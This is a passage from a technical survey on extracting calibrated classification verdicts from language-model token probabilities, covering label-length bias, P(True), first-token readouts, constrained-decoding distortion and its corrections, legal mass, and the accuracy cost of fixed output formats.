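In the film example every token has an alternative, so nothing changes. The fact-checking dataset FEVER uses the labels "SUPPORTS", "REFUTES" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO", so after "NOT" only one label is possible. Suppose each word is one token, "SUPPORTS" has a probability of 0.5, and "NOT" has 0.2, followed by 0.9 for "ENOUGH" and 0.95 for "INFO". With ordinary length normalisation, the two predictable tokens raise the average for "NOT ENOUGH INFO" to 0.56, and it becomes the verdict. Scoring only its first token keeps it at 0.2, below "SUPPORTS".

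### Label-length bias

Total likelihood favours short labels, since each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often when sorting questions from Yahoo into topics. After length normalisation it chose "Business & Finance" too often, because the probability of "Finance" after "Business &" is close to one.

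The documentation of SGLang, a program for serving language models, describes the same problem. According to SGLang's *choices methods*, the default is to pick the option with the highest average log-probability per token. With this method, even strong models asked for the capital of France choose "Antidisestablishmentarianism" over "Paris", because the later tokens of the long word are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Another setting picks the option with the most probable first token. This can also fail, as when a model asked to name a US president chooses "Donald Duck" over "Millard Fillmore".

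Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the score depend on the tokenizer. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that its widely used evaluation software divides by the number of bytes instead, so that two models with different tokenizers but the same likelihood for every text get the same score. The software reports accuracy under this rule next to accuracy under total likelihood. GPT-3's developers used token-length normalisation for most tasks, but for three question sets they subtracted the log-likelihood of the answer without the question:

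$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\text{null}})$$

Biderman and colleagues describe this difference as the pointwise mutual information between question and answer. In their description, $x_{\text{null}}$ can be an empty string or a placeholder such as "Answer:". If adding the review leaves the probability of "positive" unchanged at 0.30, the score is zero. The method needs an additional pass to score the answers without the question.

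Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine the two corrections. They take the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities and divide it by a baseline computed from inputs without content, such as "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". They tested this on eight datasets with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using five labelled examples per prompt. They measured macro-F1, the average across labels of a score that combines the share of a label's cases the model finds with the share of its uses of the label that are correct. Averaged over the datasets, macro-F1 was 54.2% with total likelihood, 54.7% with length normalisation and 63.5% with the combined correction. On Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 labels, the combined correction raised the score from 37.8% with total likelihood to 59.5%. The score fell on two datasets with only four and five labels. Applying the baseline without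 length normalisation reduced the average to 15.4%, because the division then penalised short labels so heavily that the model chose long ones regardless of the input.

The choice of readout can also reverse which of two models appears better calibrated. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) had two models with seven billion parameters sort 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five categories with names three to five tokens long. When they switched from total to length-normalised likelihood, the ECE averaged over two prompts and three levels of numerical precision rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for BioMistral, a model with additional biomedical training, and fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

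A reader who saw only one of these readouts would draw the wrong general conclusion about which model's confidence is more reliable. Rasmussen and Qin note that only total likelihood gives the model's actual distribution over the label strings, while length-normalised likelihood is a heuristic. They did not test whether rescaling each readout separately would remove the reversal.

Tokenization can cause a less visible error, because the end of the prompt and the start of the label may form different tokens together than they do apart. An early version of Rasmussen and Qin's software could therefore leave out the first token of a label. They fixed this by tokenizing the prompt and label together and checking that the result decoded to the original text.

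### Asking the model whether its answer is right

A different approach lets the model answer first and then shows it the answer with a question such as "Correct? (True | False)". The readout, called P(True), is a restricted softmax over the two replies:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"} \mid x, \hat{y})}{p(\text{"True"} \mid x, \hat{y}) + p(\text{"False"} \mid x, \hat{y})}$$

where $x$ now includes the question about correctness and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. P(True) also works for answers in free text, and it cannot change the accuracy because the label is already fixed. It costs a second pass and gives no probabilities for the other labels.

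The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In those experiments, P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples, but less so without them. More examples mainly improved calibration, with little effect on how well the score ranked right answers above wrong ones. The models also tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were correct.

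Gulati and Wunder applied this kind of self-judgment to solutions of maths problems and compared it with a small classifier trained on the same model's internal activations. When reviewers could check 5% of the answers, the classifier caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more errors, depending on the model and dataset. Alves and Vermeersch also trained a classifier on a model's internal state, which had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for token probabilities. The final token probabilities therefore leave out some of what the network computes about its own answer. However, a trained classifier needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and Gulati and Wunder's classifier became less accurate at ranking when they moved it from one set of maths problems to another.

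### Comparing the readouts

Cook and Song tested most of these methods under the same conditions. They used eleven models from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five datasets were FEVER (3 labels), SST-5 (5), the discussion posts of 20 Newsgroups (20), Banking77 (77) and the assistant requests of CLINC150 (151). Each prompt listed all the labels but contained no solved examples, and the models did not reason before answering.

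All the methods in the first group except P(True) need only the model's text. Sampling runs the model ten times and uses the share of runs that agree as the confidence. With verbalised confidence, the model writes out its confidence, here either as a percentage or as one of five phrases from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". Cook and Song convert these phrases to 20%, 40% and so on. The averages cover nine models and exclude the two Llama models.

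| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, counted as 100% | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Percentage, written before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Percentage, written after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Phrase, written before the label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 |
| Phrase, written after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
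| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |

The second group reads the probabilities of the labels themselves, either as plain text or inside a JSON object.

| Readout | Plain: accuracy | Plain: AUROC | Plain: ECE | JSON: accuracy | JSON: AUROC | JSON: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.713 | 0.760 | 0.222 |
| Total, diverging tokens only | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
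| Length-normalised | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 | 0.681 | 0.738 | 0.249 |
| Length-normalised, diverging tokens only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.185 |
| Google's correction | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.760 | 0.203 |
| Google's correction, diverging tokens only | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.220 | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.218 |
| Probability tree | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.222 |
| Single letters as labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.683 | 0.766 | 0.247 |

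Token probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones much better than written confidence does. P(True) comes close, and Cook and Song found no statistically significant difference between it and the best readout. Sampling did poorly, probably because most models returned the same label nearly every time.

The written phrases are better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.150 compared with about 0.22 for most token readouts. They rank answers less well, which Cook and Song attribute to their having only five levels. In a more extreme case, Alves and Vermeersch found that their model's written scores had a low ECE of 0.07 but took only 8 different values across 10,705 answers and ranked the answers little better than chance. Token probabilities are the better choice for deciding which verdicts a person should check, despite their higher ECE. Cook and Song expect that rescaling would reduce this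 error, but they did not test it.

In plain text, all the readouts of full labels have the same average accuracy, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense gained nine points by changing the readout. The prompts probably explain the difference. Theirs did not list the labels, so with five examples, the model had to predict the wording of most of the 77 banking labels without having seen them. Listing the labels in the prompt should make the model less likely to favour a label for its length.

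JSON brings some of the bias back. Under length normalisation, the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller models, fell to 0.508. Scoring only the diverging tokens brought it back to 0.713, so the errors came from the tokens that the model had no choice about. Calibration can depend on these tokens even when accuracy doesn't. In plain text, Qwen 3.5 9B had an accuracy of about 0.75 with either form of length normalisation, but its ECE was 0.328 when all tokens were scored and 0.053 when only the diverging ones were.

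With Gemma 4's tokenizer, skipping the forced tokens also reduced the number of decoding steps by 96% on Banking77, 92% on CLINC150 and 88% on 20 Newsgroups. Running time falls by less because of other overheads.

Replacing the labels with single letters reduces the work to one step, but it lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. Small models lost the most accuracy. In plain text with constrained output, Gemma 4 E2B fell from 0.639 to 0.545, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma only from 0.801 to 0.795. Some models are also biased towards particular letters. For a large model, the gain in speed may justify the small loss of accuracy.

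Constrained output also prevents malformed replies, but these were so rare that the constraint had little effect on accuracy. The exception was the smallest Llama model on Banking77, where plain-text constraints corrected 1.7% of the answers but made 11.6% wrong.

The best combination depends on the purpose. Gemma 4 31B reached an accuracy of 0.802 with either written phrases or a JSON readout, but its AUROC was 0.673 with the phrases and 0.775 with the readout. Qwen 3.5 9B with Google's correction had a higher AUROC, 0.802, but a lower accuracy, 0.750. On the same datasets, the commercial decision model Jev had an accuracy of 0.788, an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086, and no open combination beat it on both accuracy and AUROC. Cook and Song used one English prompt per method and dataset, so small differences between methods may not carry over to other prompts.

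### When the first token is not the answer

A readout assumes that the model would give its answer at the position where the software reads. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on six chat models by comparing the most probable option letter at the first position with the answer in the full reply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 9.0% for Mixtral. The Llama model's accuracy was 34.9% when measured from the first token and 41.0% when measured from its written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU.

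Some mismatches came from replies that began with "Sure" or with a refusal, and others came from the prompt. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token readout for the largest Llama 2 model was C for about 85% of opinion questions, though the model's written answers were more evenly spread.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure in first-token prediction. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not a label, as when a reply starts "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the token looks like a label but has another role, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

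Their remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the next token. The model processes the phrase as text it has already written, so a label is the natural continuation. Across 14 tests, this raised the average accuracy of eight open models by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most. Its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, although adding an instruction to the prompt had already raised it to 70.2%. On a test of moral decisions, however, prefilling lowered an older Gemma model's score from 77.5% to 64.3%.

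Ahnert and colleagues found a smaller benefit from prefilling in 32 million simulated survey answers from ten open models. They measured how well each method predicted real people's answers. In three election surveys, starting the reply with "My answer is" raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.07 over reading the first token. Having the model write its choice in a constrained JSON field raised it by 0.15 to 0.24. On a survey of social attitudes, the prefix made the predictions slightly worse and the JSON field made no significant difference.

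The problem also affects recent judges. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, gave five open models pairs of answers to compare, showed each pair in both orders and asked for a single character. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 mostly technical comparisons, the three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict in at least one order for 12% to 49% of pairs. The two judges from other families did so for under 3%.

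A readout that compares only the two verdict tokens still returns a verdict for these pairs. When the order of the answers was swapped in 924 of them, the readout reversed its choice 89.7% of the time, picking the same position in both orders. In all but two of those reversals, it picked the answer shown first. When the judges wrote out a full reply instead, the reversal rate was 47.5%.

Despite this, accuracy differed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most, because the judges were near chance on the difficult pairs with either method. A developer who needs only average accuracy might never notice the problem. But anyone measuring how much the order of the answers affects a judge would overestimate the effect, and the confidence attached to an individual verdict could be meaningless.

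It is hard to predict how often a judge will begin its reply with a verdict. Qwen3 8B did so in both orders for 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and for 68% when they were 1 and 2. On LLMBar, a set of simpler comparisons, the share was 100%. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting this rate, which can be measured with one pass for each presentation and without correct answers. They also suggest using the first token when it is a verdict and having the model write a full reply only when it isn't. This avoided 85.5% of the full replies in their tests.

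Even when a judge's first token was a valid verdict, the judge went on to argue for the other answer in 0% to 5.5% of sampled pairs, depending on the model. Only the Qwen3 models started with other tokens often enough for a comparison. All five judges had at most eight billion parameters, so the rates may differ for larger judges.

Reading the label probability after the model has written its reasons avoids these mismatches but changes what the probability measures. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether judges had nearly chosen the label "conflicting" before giving another verdict. The required JSON put a reasoning field before the verdict, so the model had already committed to a verdict in its reasoning when it reached the label. A probability close to 1 at that point mostly reflects how reliably the model repeats its own conclusion, and it can be just as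 high when the conclusion is wrong.

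## How masking changes the probabilities

A mask rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step without accounting for what can follow them, which can change the verdict. The rescaling also hides how much probability the labels had beforehand, so a confident answer and a forced one can look the same.

### Rescaling one step at a time

Suppose a model rates a film review with one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", and always stops after a complete label. For the first token, it gives "very" a probability of 0.40, "positive" 0.30, "negative" 0.10 and "neutral" 0.05. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.35 and "negative" 0.05. The other 0.60 goes to words such as "good" that don't continue any of the labels.

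The mask first divides the four permitted probabilities by their sum, 0.85, which raises "very" from 0.40 to 0.47. After "very", the permitted probabilities sum to 0.40, so dividing by that sum raises "positive" from 0.35 to 0.875. Masked sampling returns "very positive" with probability 0.47 × 0.875 = 0.41. Without the mask, the probability of that label is 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, less than half the 0.30 for "positive".

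A different approach is to keep the model's relative preferences among complete outputs. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the output $w$, and $L$ the set of permitted outputs. The true conditional distribution is

$$Q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{w' \in L} P(w')} \quad \text{for } w \in L$$

In the example, the five labels have a total probability of 0.61, and each label's share of that total is its true conditional probability.

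| Label | Without a mask | Masked sampling | True conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 35% | 49% |
| Very positive | 0.14 | 41% | 23% |
| Negative | 0.10 | 12% | 16% |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 6% | 8% |
| Very negative | 0.02 | 6% | 3% |

Masking raises the probability of "positive" from 0.30 to 0.35, which is consistent with the earlier theorem that masking cannot lower the probability of a permitted correct answer. But it raises the probability of "very positive" much more, making that the most likely verdict. Greedy decoding would also return "very positive", because "very" is the most probable first token.

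The mask leaves out a correction factor, $c(u)$: the probability that the model, writing freely after the text $u$, will end with a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call it expected future grammaticality. With it, the true conditional probability of the next token $v$ is

$$Q(v \mid u) = \frac{P(v \mid u)\, c(uv)}{\sum_{v'} P(v' \mid u)\, c(uv')}$$

Masked sampling uses the same formula but sets the factor to 1 for every permitted token and 0 for all other tokens. In the film example, the actual factor is 0.40 after "very" and 1 after the other three tokens. Using these values instead of the mask's lowers the probability of "very" as the first token from 0.47 to 0.26.

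Alpay and Senturk prove that the two distributions agree at a given step exactly when the factor is the same for all permitted tokens. They also prove that the KL divergence, which measures how much the distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical, is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. For the first token in the film example, this limit is 0.92 and the actual divergence is 0.10, so the limit can be loose. In another of their examples, with only two valid outputs, masking picks one of them 40% of the time although its true conditional probability is about 6%.

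*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example of this effect, in which a code model has to name a PyTorch function for the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, at 57.44%, was `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in the installed version. Its second, at 19.21%, was `linalg.matrix_rank`, which does. Masking raised the probability of `matrix_power`, a different operation, from 0.20% to 57.70%. The mask allowed the first token, `matrix`, because some valid names start with it. It then blocked `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point, and the software could no longer switch to `linalg`.

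### Exact probabilities for a short list

With a short list of labels, the software can avoid this problem by scoring every label in full and dividing each score by the total. This total-likelihood readout differs from the masked distribution, which the probability tree gives. The result is exact for one way of splitting each label into tokens, and the software can then pick the top label or sample one from the list.

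For classification, the choice often makes little difference. In Cook and Song's tests with plain-text labels, the two readouts had the same average accuracy and almost the same AUROC. Their prompts listed all the labels, so a model that began a label probably almost always finished it, which would keep the correction factor close to 1. The risk is greater when the model's most likely answer isn't on the list but begins the same way as one that is. If a list for routing messages contains "billing address" and "disputed charge", a model that would otherwise write "billing dispute" could output "billing address".

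Scoring every output is impossible when the output contains free text, such as a judge's reasons, or follows an open grammar like that of a programming language. Park and colleagues explain that there is also no general shortcut for computing the correction factor, because the model's probability for each token depends on all the tokens before it, even though the grammar breaks down into separate rules.

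### Corrections for open grammars

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without a mask and the software discards invalid outputs. The remaining outputs follow the true conditional distribution exactly. But in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) found that only 2 of 500 outputs from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model were valid under a grammar for database test files.

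Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the true conditional distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Their method, ASAp, estimates the correction factors from repeated samples. It starts with ordinary masking, where every permitted continuation has a factor of 1. After each sample, it lowers the factors along that output to account for the probability the mask removed. In the film example, the permitted continuations of "very" have a total probability of only 0.40. If the first sample is "very positive", ASAp lowers the factor for "very" to 0.40, and the next sample follows the true distribution. If the first sample is "neutral", the factor for "very" stays at 1.

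With a larger grammar, ASAp has to find the invalid continuations one by one. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), it works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but is about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many errors. In Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' database test, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the true distribution than samples from plain masking. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full SQL grammar.

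Newer methods use a quantity that masking already produces. Let $Z_i$ be the legal mass at step $i$. Masking divides by $Z_i$ at every step, so the probability $q(w)$ of a complete output of $n$ tokens under masking is

$$q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

Weighting each sample by the product of its legal masses therefore corrects the distortion. The weight is 0.85 for "positive" and 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 for "very positive". If the software accepts each masked sample with probability equal to its weight and otherwise samples again, the accepted labels follow the true conditional distribution.

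Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) also accept or reject masked samples in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*. If the software rejects $K$ samples in a row, it draws $K$ more and picks among them by weight. Ye and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. One of their applications is selecting items from a fixed set of products or documents.

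Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the model is still generating text. It generates several outputs in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight outputs with copies of high-weight ones. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues compared this method, using five parallel outputs, with a faster sampler that gives the same distribution as masking.

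| Task | Accuracy: masking | Accuracy: corrected | Seconds: masking | Seconds: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 | 0.608 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 0.781 | 0.903 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Planning goals | 0.180 | 0.528 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Text patterns | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The correction made no real difference on the last two tasks. Lipkin and colleagues attribute this to the exact checks in those tasks, which allow a partial output only if some valid completion exists. In the JSON task, the check detected some errors only once the document was complete, so part of the gain probably came from avoiding invalid documents. A judge with a correct mask for a few labels is more like the last two tasks than the JSON task.

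Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a finished masked output instead. At each step, their software cuts the output at some point, has the model write a new ending under the mask, and randomly keeps or rejects the new version. The chance of keeping it depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions and on how likely the procedure is to turn each into the other. After ten steps, the KL divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking alone, depending on how they chose the cut. The best variant rewrote the whole output at each step. All their tests used one model, and every step requires more generation.

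AdapTrack also goes back, but only when the mask has removed a large share of the probability. In the PyTorch example, blocking `rank` shows that `matrix` should have had a probability of 0.55% instead of 60.46%. AdapTrack therefore keeps `matrix` in about 1% of cases and otherwise returns to the first token. On 1,000 code files from GitHub, it raised the share of correct function names from 35.6% to 49.3% for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the same model solved 65.4% of problems without a constraint, 64.2% with masking and 69.2% with AdapTrack. Choosing a function name is similar to classification with a long label list, so the function-name result is the strongest evidence here that the distortion can cause wrong decisions.

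Another approach predicts the correction factor with a smaller model. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences, to imitate the language model, then uses it to calculate how likely each partial output is to end validly. On database queries, plain masking was 59.8% accurate. Reweighting eight parallel outputs raised accuracy to 67.2%, and adding the prediction raised it to 69.1%. With a single output, however, the prediction lowered accuracy to 56.2%. The method took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for masking.

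Dang and colleagues also tested a simpler change that does not estimate probabilities. Their mask blocks any token after which no valid output fits within the remaining token limit. This guarantees a complete output, and it increased generation time by only 10% over unconstrained decoding. Ordinary masking with four parallel outputs satisfied the JSON constraint in 95.3% of function calls.

Özgü and colleagues avoid most of the extra computation by training a small predictor once for each grammar. It estimates the factor from the candidate token and the state of the grammar engine. For training, they have the language model write 1,000 outputs without a constraint and record which are valid. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictor, came closer to the true distribution than masking did on 12 of 14 grammars for a formal logic task. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared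 with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The results were less consistent on database queries, where masking was still best on one of the four examples.

Özgü and colleagues measured only how closely the outputs followed the model's own distribution. Such a correction can improve accuracy only if the model's preferences among valid outputs are already good.

### How little probability the labels had

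Suppose a judge answers a yes-or-no question about two texts. For the first text, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18. For the second, it gives "Yes" 0.04 and "No" 0.01. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities gives 80% "Yes" for both texts, but that sum, the legal mass, was 0.90 for the first text and only 0.05 for the second.

The corrections for open grammars don't solve this problem, because the true conditional distribution also divides by the total. That total is the correction factor before the model has written anything. In the film example, it is 0.61, so the model would have written something other than a label 39% of the time.

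A low legal mass means different things depending on which tokens have the rest of the probability, and the 80% doesn't show which tokens those are. For the second text, most of the rest could be on "yes" in lower case, in which case the readout only needs to include that form. It could also be on "The", as the start of a full sentence, on "Sorry", as the start of a refusal, or on "Partly", which would mean that neither label fits.

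### Crediting synonyms

*The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) studies the case where masking removes the probability given to synonyms of the permitted labels. For example, a model might give most of its probability to "thrilling" when the only permitted labels are "joy" and "sadness". The paper calls this discarded evidence the silent vote and argues that losing it makes confidence in the permitted labels too high.

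Their method, Semantic Softmax, takes the 50 most probable tokens and compares each one with every label. The comparison uses the model's output embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in its final layer. If $s(v, l)$ is the cosine similarity between token $v$ and label $l$, the token's weight for that label is

$$w(v, l) = \max(0,\; s(v, l) - 0.8)$$

A label's score is the sum of the token probabilities, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the token's similarity to the label. Dividing each score by the total over all labels gives the final probabilities. A label has a similarity of 1 with itself and therefore a weight of 0.2. A synonym with a similarity of 0.9 counts half as much, and a token with a similarity of 0.8 or below doesn't count.

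Suppose "joy" has a probability of 0.06, "sadness" has 0.02, and "grief" has 0.10 and a similarity of 0.9 with "sadness". The usual readout gives "joy" 75%. Including "grief" as a synonym gives scores of 0.012 for "joy" and 0.014 for "sadness", so "joy" falls to 46% and the predicted label changes to "sadness". A synonym can also raise confidence in the original label. If "delight" had the 0.10 instead of "grief", with a similarity of 0.9 to "joy", the probability of "joy" would rise to 85%.

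Badhe and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-3 (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion), using two datasets. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labeled from a set of 28 emotions, many of which overlap. The second dataset contains ambiguous comments from Civil Comments, whose toxicity scores are averages over several human raters.

| Model and dataset | AUROC: standard | AUROC: with synonyms | Macro-F1: standard | Macro-F1: with synonyms |
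|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, GoEmotions | 0.712 | 0.763 | 0.229 | 0.267 |
| Qwen-3, Civil Comments | 0.784 | 0.882 | 0.412 | 0.451 |
| Phi-4-mini, GoEmotions | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.236 | 0.253 |
| Phi-4-mini, Civil Comments | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.421 | 0.451 |

The AUROC here probably measures how well the scores separate the classes, rather than how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Calibration improved far more than AUROC. On Civil Comments, the ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for Qwen-3 and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi-4-mini. On GoEmotions, it fell from 0.574 to about 0.07 for Qwen-3, and Phi-4-mini reached 0.065. For the comment "I would just mute this troll", the human average was 0.70, while the standard readout gave 0.94 and the new one gave 0.72.

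These are large improvements, but synonyms may not explain all of them. In a sensitivity test, a similarity threshold of 0.8 gave the lowest ECE, about 0.11 with 50 tokens. At thresholds of 0.85 and above, the ECE stayed at 0.18, which suggests that hardly any tokens besides the labels still counted. The standard method had an ECE of about 0.4 or more in the main experiments, so if the sensitivity test used similar data, something other than synonyms must have contributed to the improvement. Badhe and colleagues compared their method only with the standard readout, not with temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using labelled examples.

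The evidence comes from two small models and two English datasets, and both models' accuracy remained low. The method needs access to the model's embeddings, which hosted services usually don't provide. It also assumes that similar embeddings mean similar labels, which is risky for a judge because opposites such as "supported" and "unsupported" appear in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings. For a judge with two or three labels, a developer can instead list the accepted forms by hand and add up their probabilities.

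### Legal mass as a warning signal

Semantic Softmax also divides by a total, so it can still turn a small amount of evidence into a high confidence. To preserve a record of how much evidence there was, a program can return the legal mass with the verdict. It must record the legal mass before applying the mask, because the probabilities of the permitted tokens always add up to 1 afterwards. For labels of several tokens, the total probability of the complete labels is more informative than the legal mass at the first step. In the film example, the legal mass at the first step is 0.85, but the total over complete labels is only 0.61.

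Lipkin and colleagues use low legal mass to detect dead ends in text generation. For example, if no word may have more than five letters, a model that has written "30-yr fixed mortg" has no natural way to continue. The legal mass drops sharply, and their software gives that output less weight. This shows that the signal is useful during generation, but they did not test whether it predicts wrong verdicts in a classifier.

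Villuri and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges. When a judge's most probable first token was not a verdict, the forced readout usually favoured the same position after the answers were swapped. Their check is related to legal mass but not identical, because the most probable token can be something other than a label even when the labels' total probability is fairly high.

A verdict can be wrong even when the legal mass is high. An instruction to reply only with "Yes" or "No" can push the legal mass close to 1 even when neither answer fits, because the model is following the format. A low legal mass may only mean that the model tends to start its reply with "The". A developer can check why the mass is low by letting the model answer some of those inputs without a mask and reading the replies. A threshold for passing cases to a person should come from labelled examples for the same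 prompt and model, since changing either can shift the legal mass without affecting accuracy.

### A label for cases that do not fit

An explicit label such as "none of these" or "cannot tell" lets the model give an answer that the mask would otherwise remove. If the judge of the second text had a third option, "Unclear", it might give it a probability of 0.70 and leave "Yes" at 0.04 and "No" at 0.01. After masking, "Unclear" would have 93%, and the program would no longer receive a confident "Yes". The new label's probability won't necessarily equal the probability that the mask previously removed, because adding an option to the prompt can change the probabilities of all the others.

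The two wordings also cover different problems. "None of these" means the list lacks the right answer, so the developer may need to add a label. "Cannot tell" means the input doesn't contain enough information, so the program may need to retrieve another document. The fact-checking dataset FEVER treats "NOT ENOUGH INFO" as the correct answer for some claims, so a model that chooses it for those claims has completed the task. If a single label covered both of these cases and refusals, the program couldn't determine which one had occurred.

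A model may choose such a label for difficult cases it could have answered, or guess when it should have chosen the label. Badhe and colleagues' experiments did not include one, so they don't show whether it would work better than crediting synonyms. To measure both errors, a developer needs some test cases with an answer on the list and some without. The developer should report accuracy on the answered cases alongside the share of cases answered, because a judge that answers only the easiest cases can have a higher accuracy.

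## Reasoning before the verdict and the cost of a fixed format

Even if the label set is complete, a mask that permits only a label makes the model choose one without first writing out the steps it may need to work out which is right.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a worker who earns 10 dollars an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. For a 45-hour week, a model that writes freely writes down 400 dollars of regular pay and 60 dollars of overtime, then adds them. Each result it writes becomes input for the next step. If the reply must begin with `{"answer":`, the model has to give the total of 460 before it has written either amount. A judge that checks a solution to this problem needs to do the same arithmetic, whereas the library judge only has to compare two dates.

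*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a proof that a model with a finite set of outputs and no reasoning tokens can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested how output format affects accuracy on 100 competition maths problems. GPT-4o solved 56% of them with free reasoning, 17% when the prompt asked for JSON with only an answer field, and 59% when the JSON also had a reasoning field. Three other models lost at most about 5 percentage points with the answer-only format. They could still reason before the JSON because no mask constrained their output, which may explain the difference. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, which in practice left no room for written reasoning, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

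*The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the typical failure as "wrong answer, valid schema". It predicts that small models are most at risk, because they may need to write out partial arithmetic and because following the schema takes up more of their capacity.

### The original losses and the reply

Tam and colleagues compared a model's accuracy when it wrote plain text, when it followed a prompt that asked for JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field, and when it ran in JSON mode, a service setting meant to ensure valid JSON. The tasks included solving school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, joining the last letters of four names (a puzzle called Last Letter), and choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient. The table shows accuracy in percent.

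| Task | Model | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
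| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

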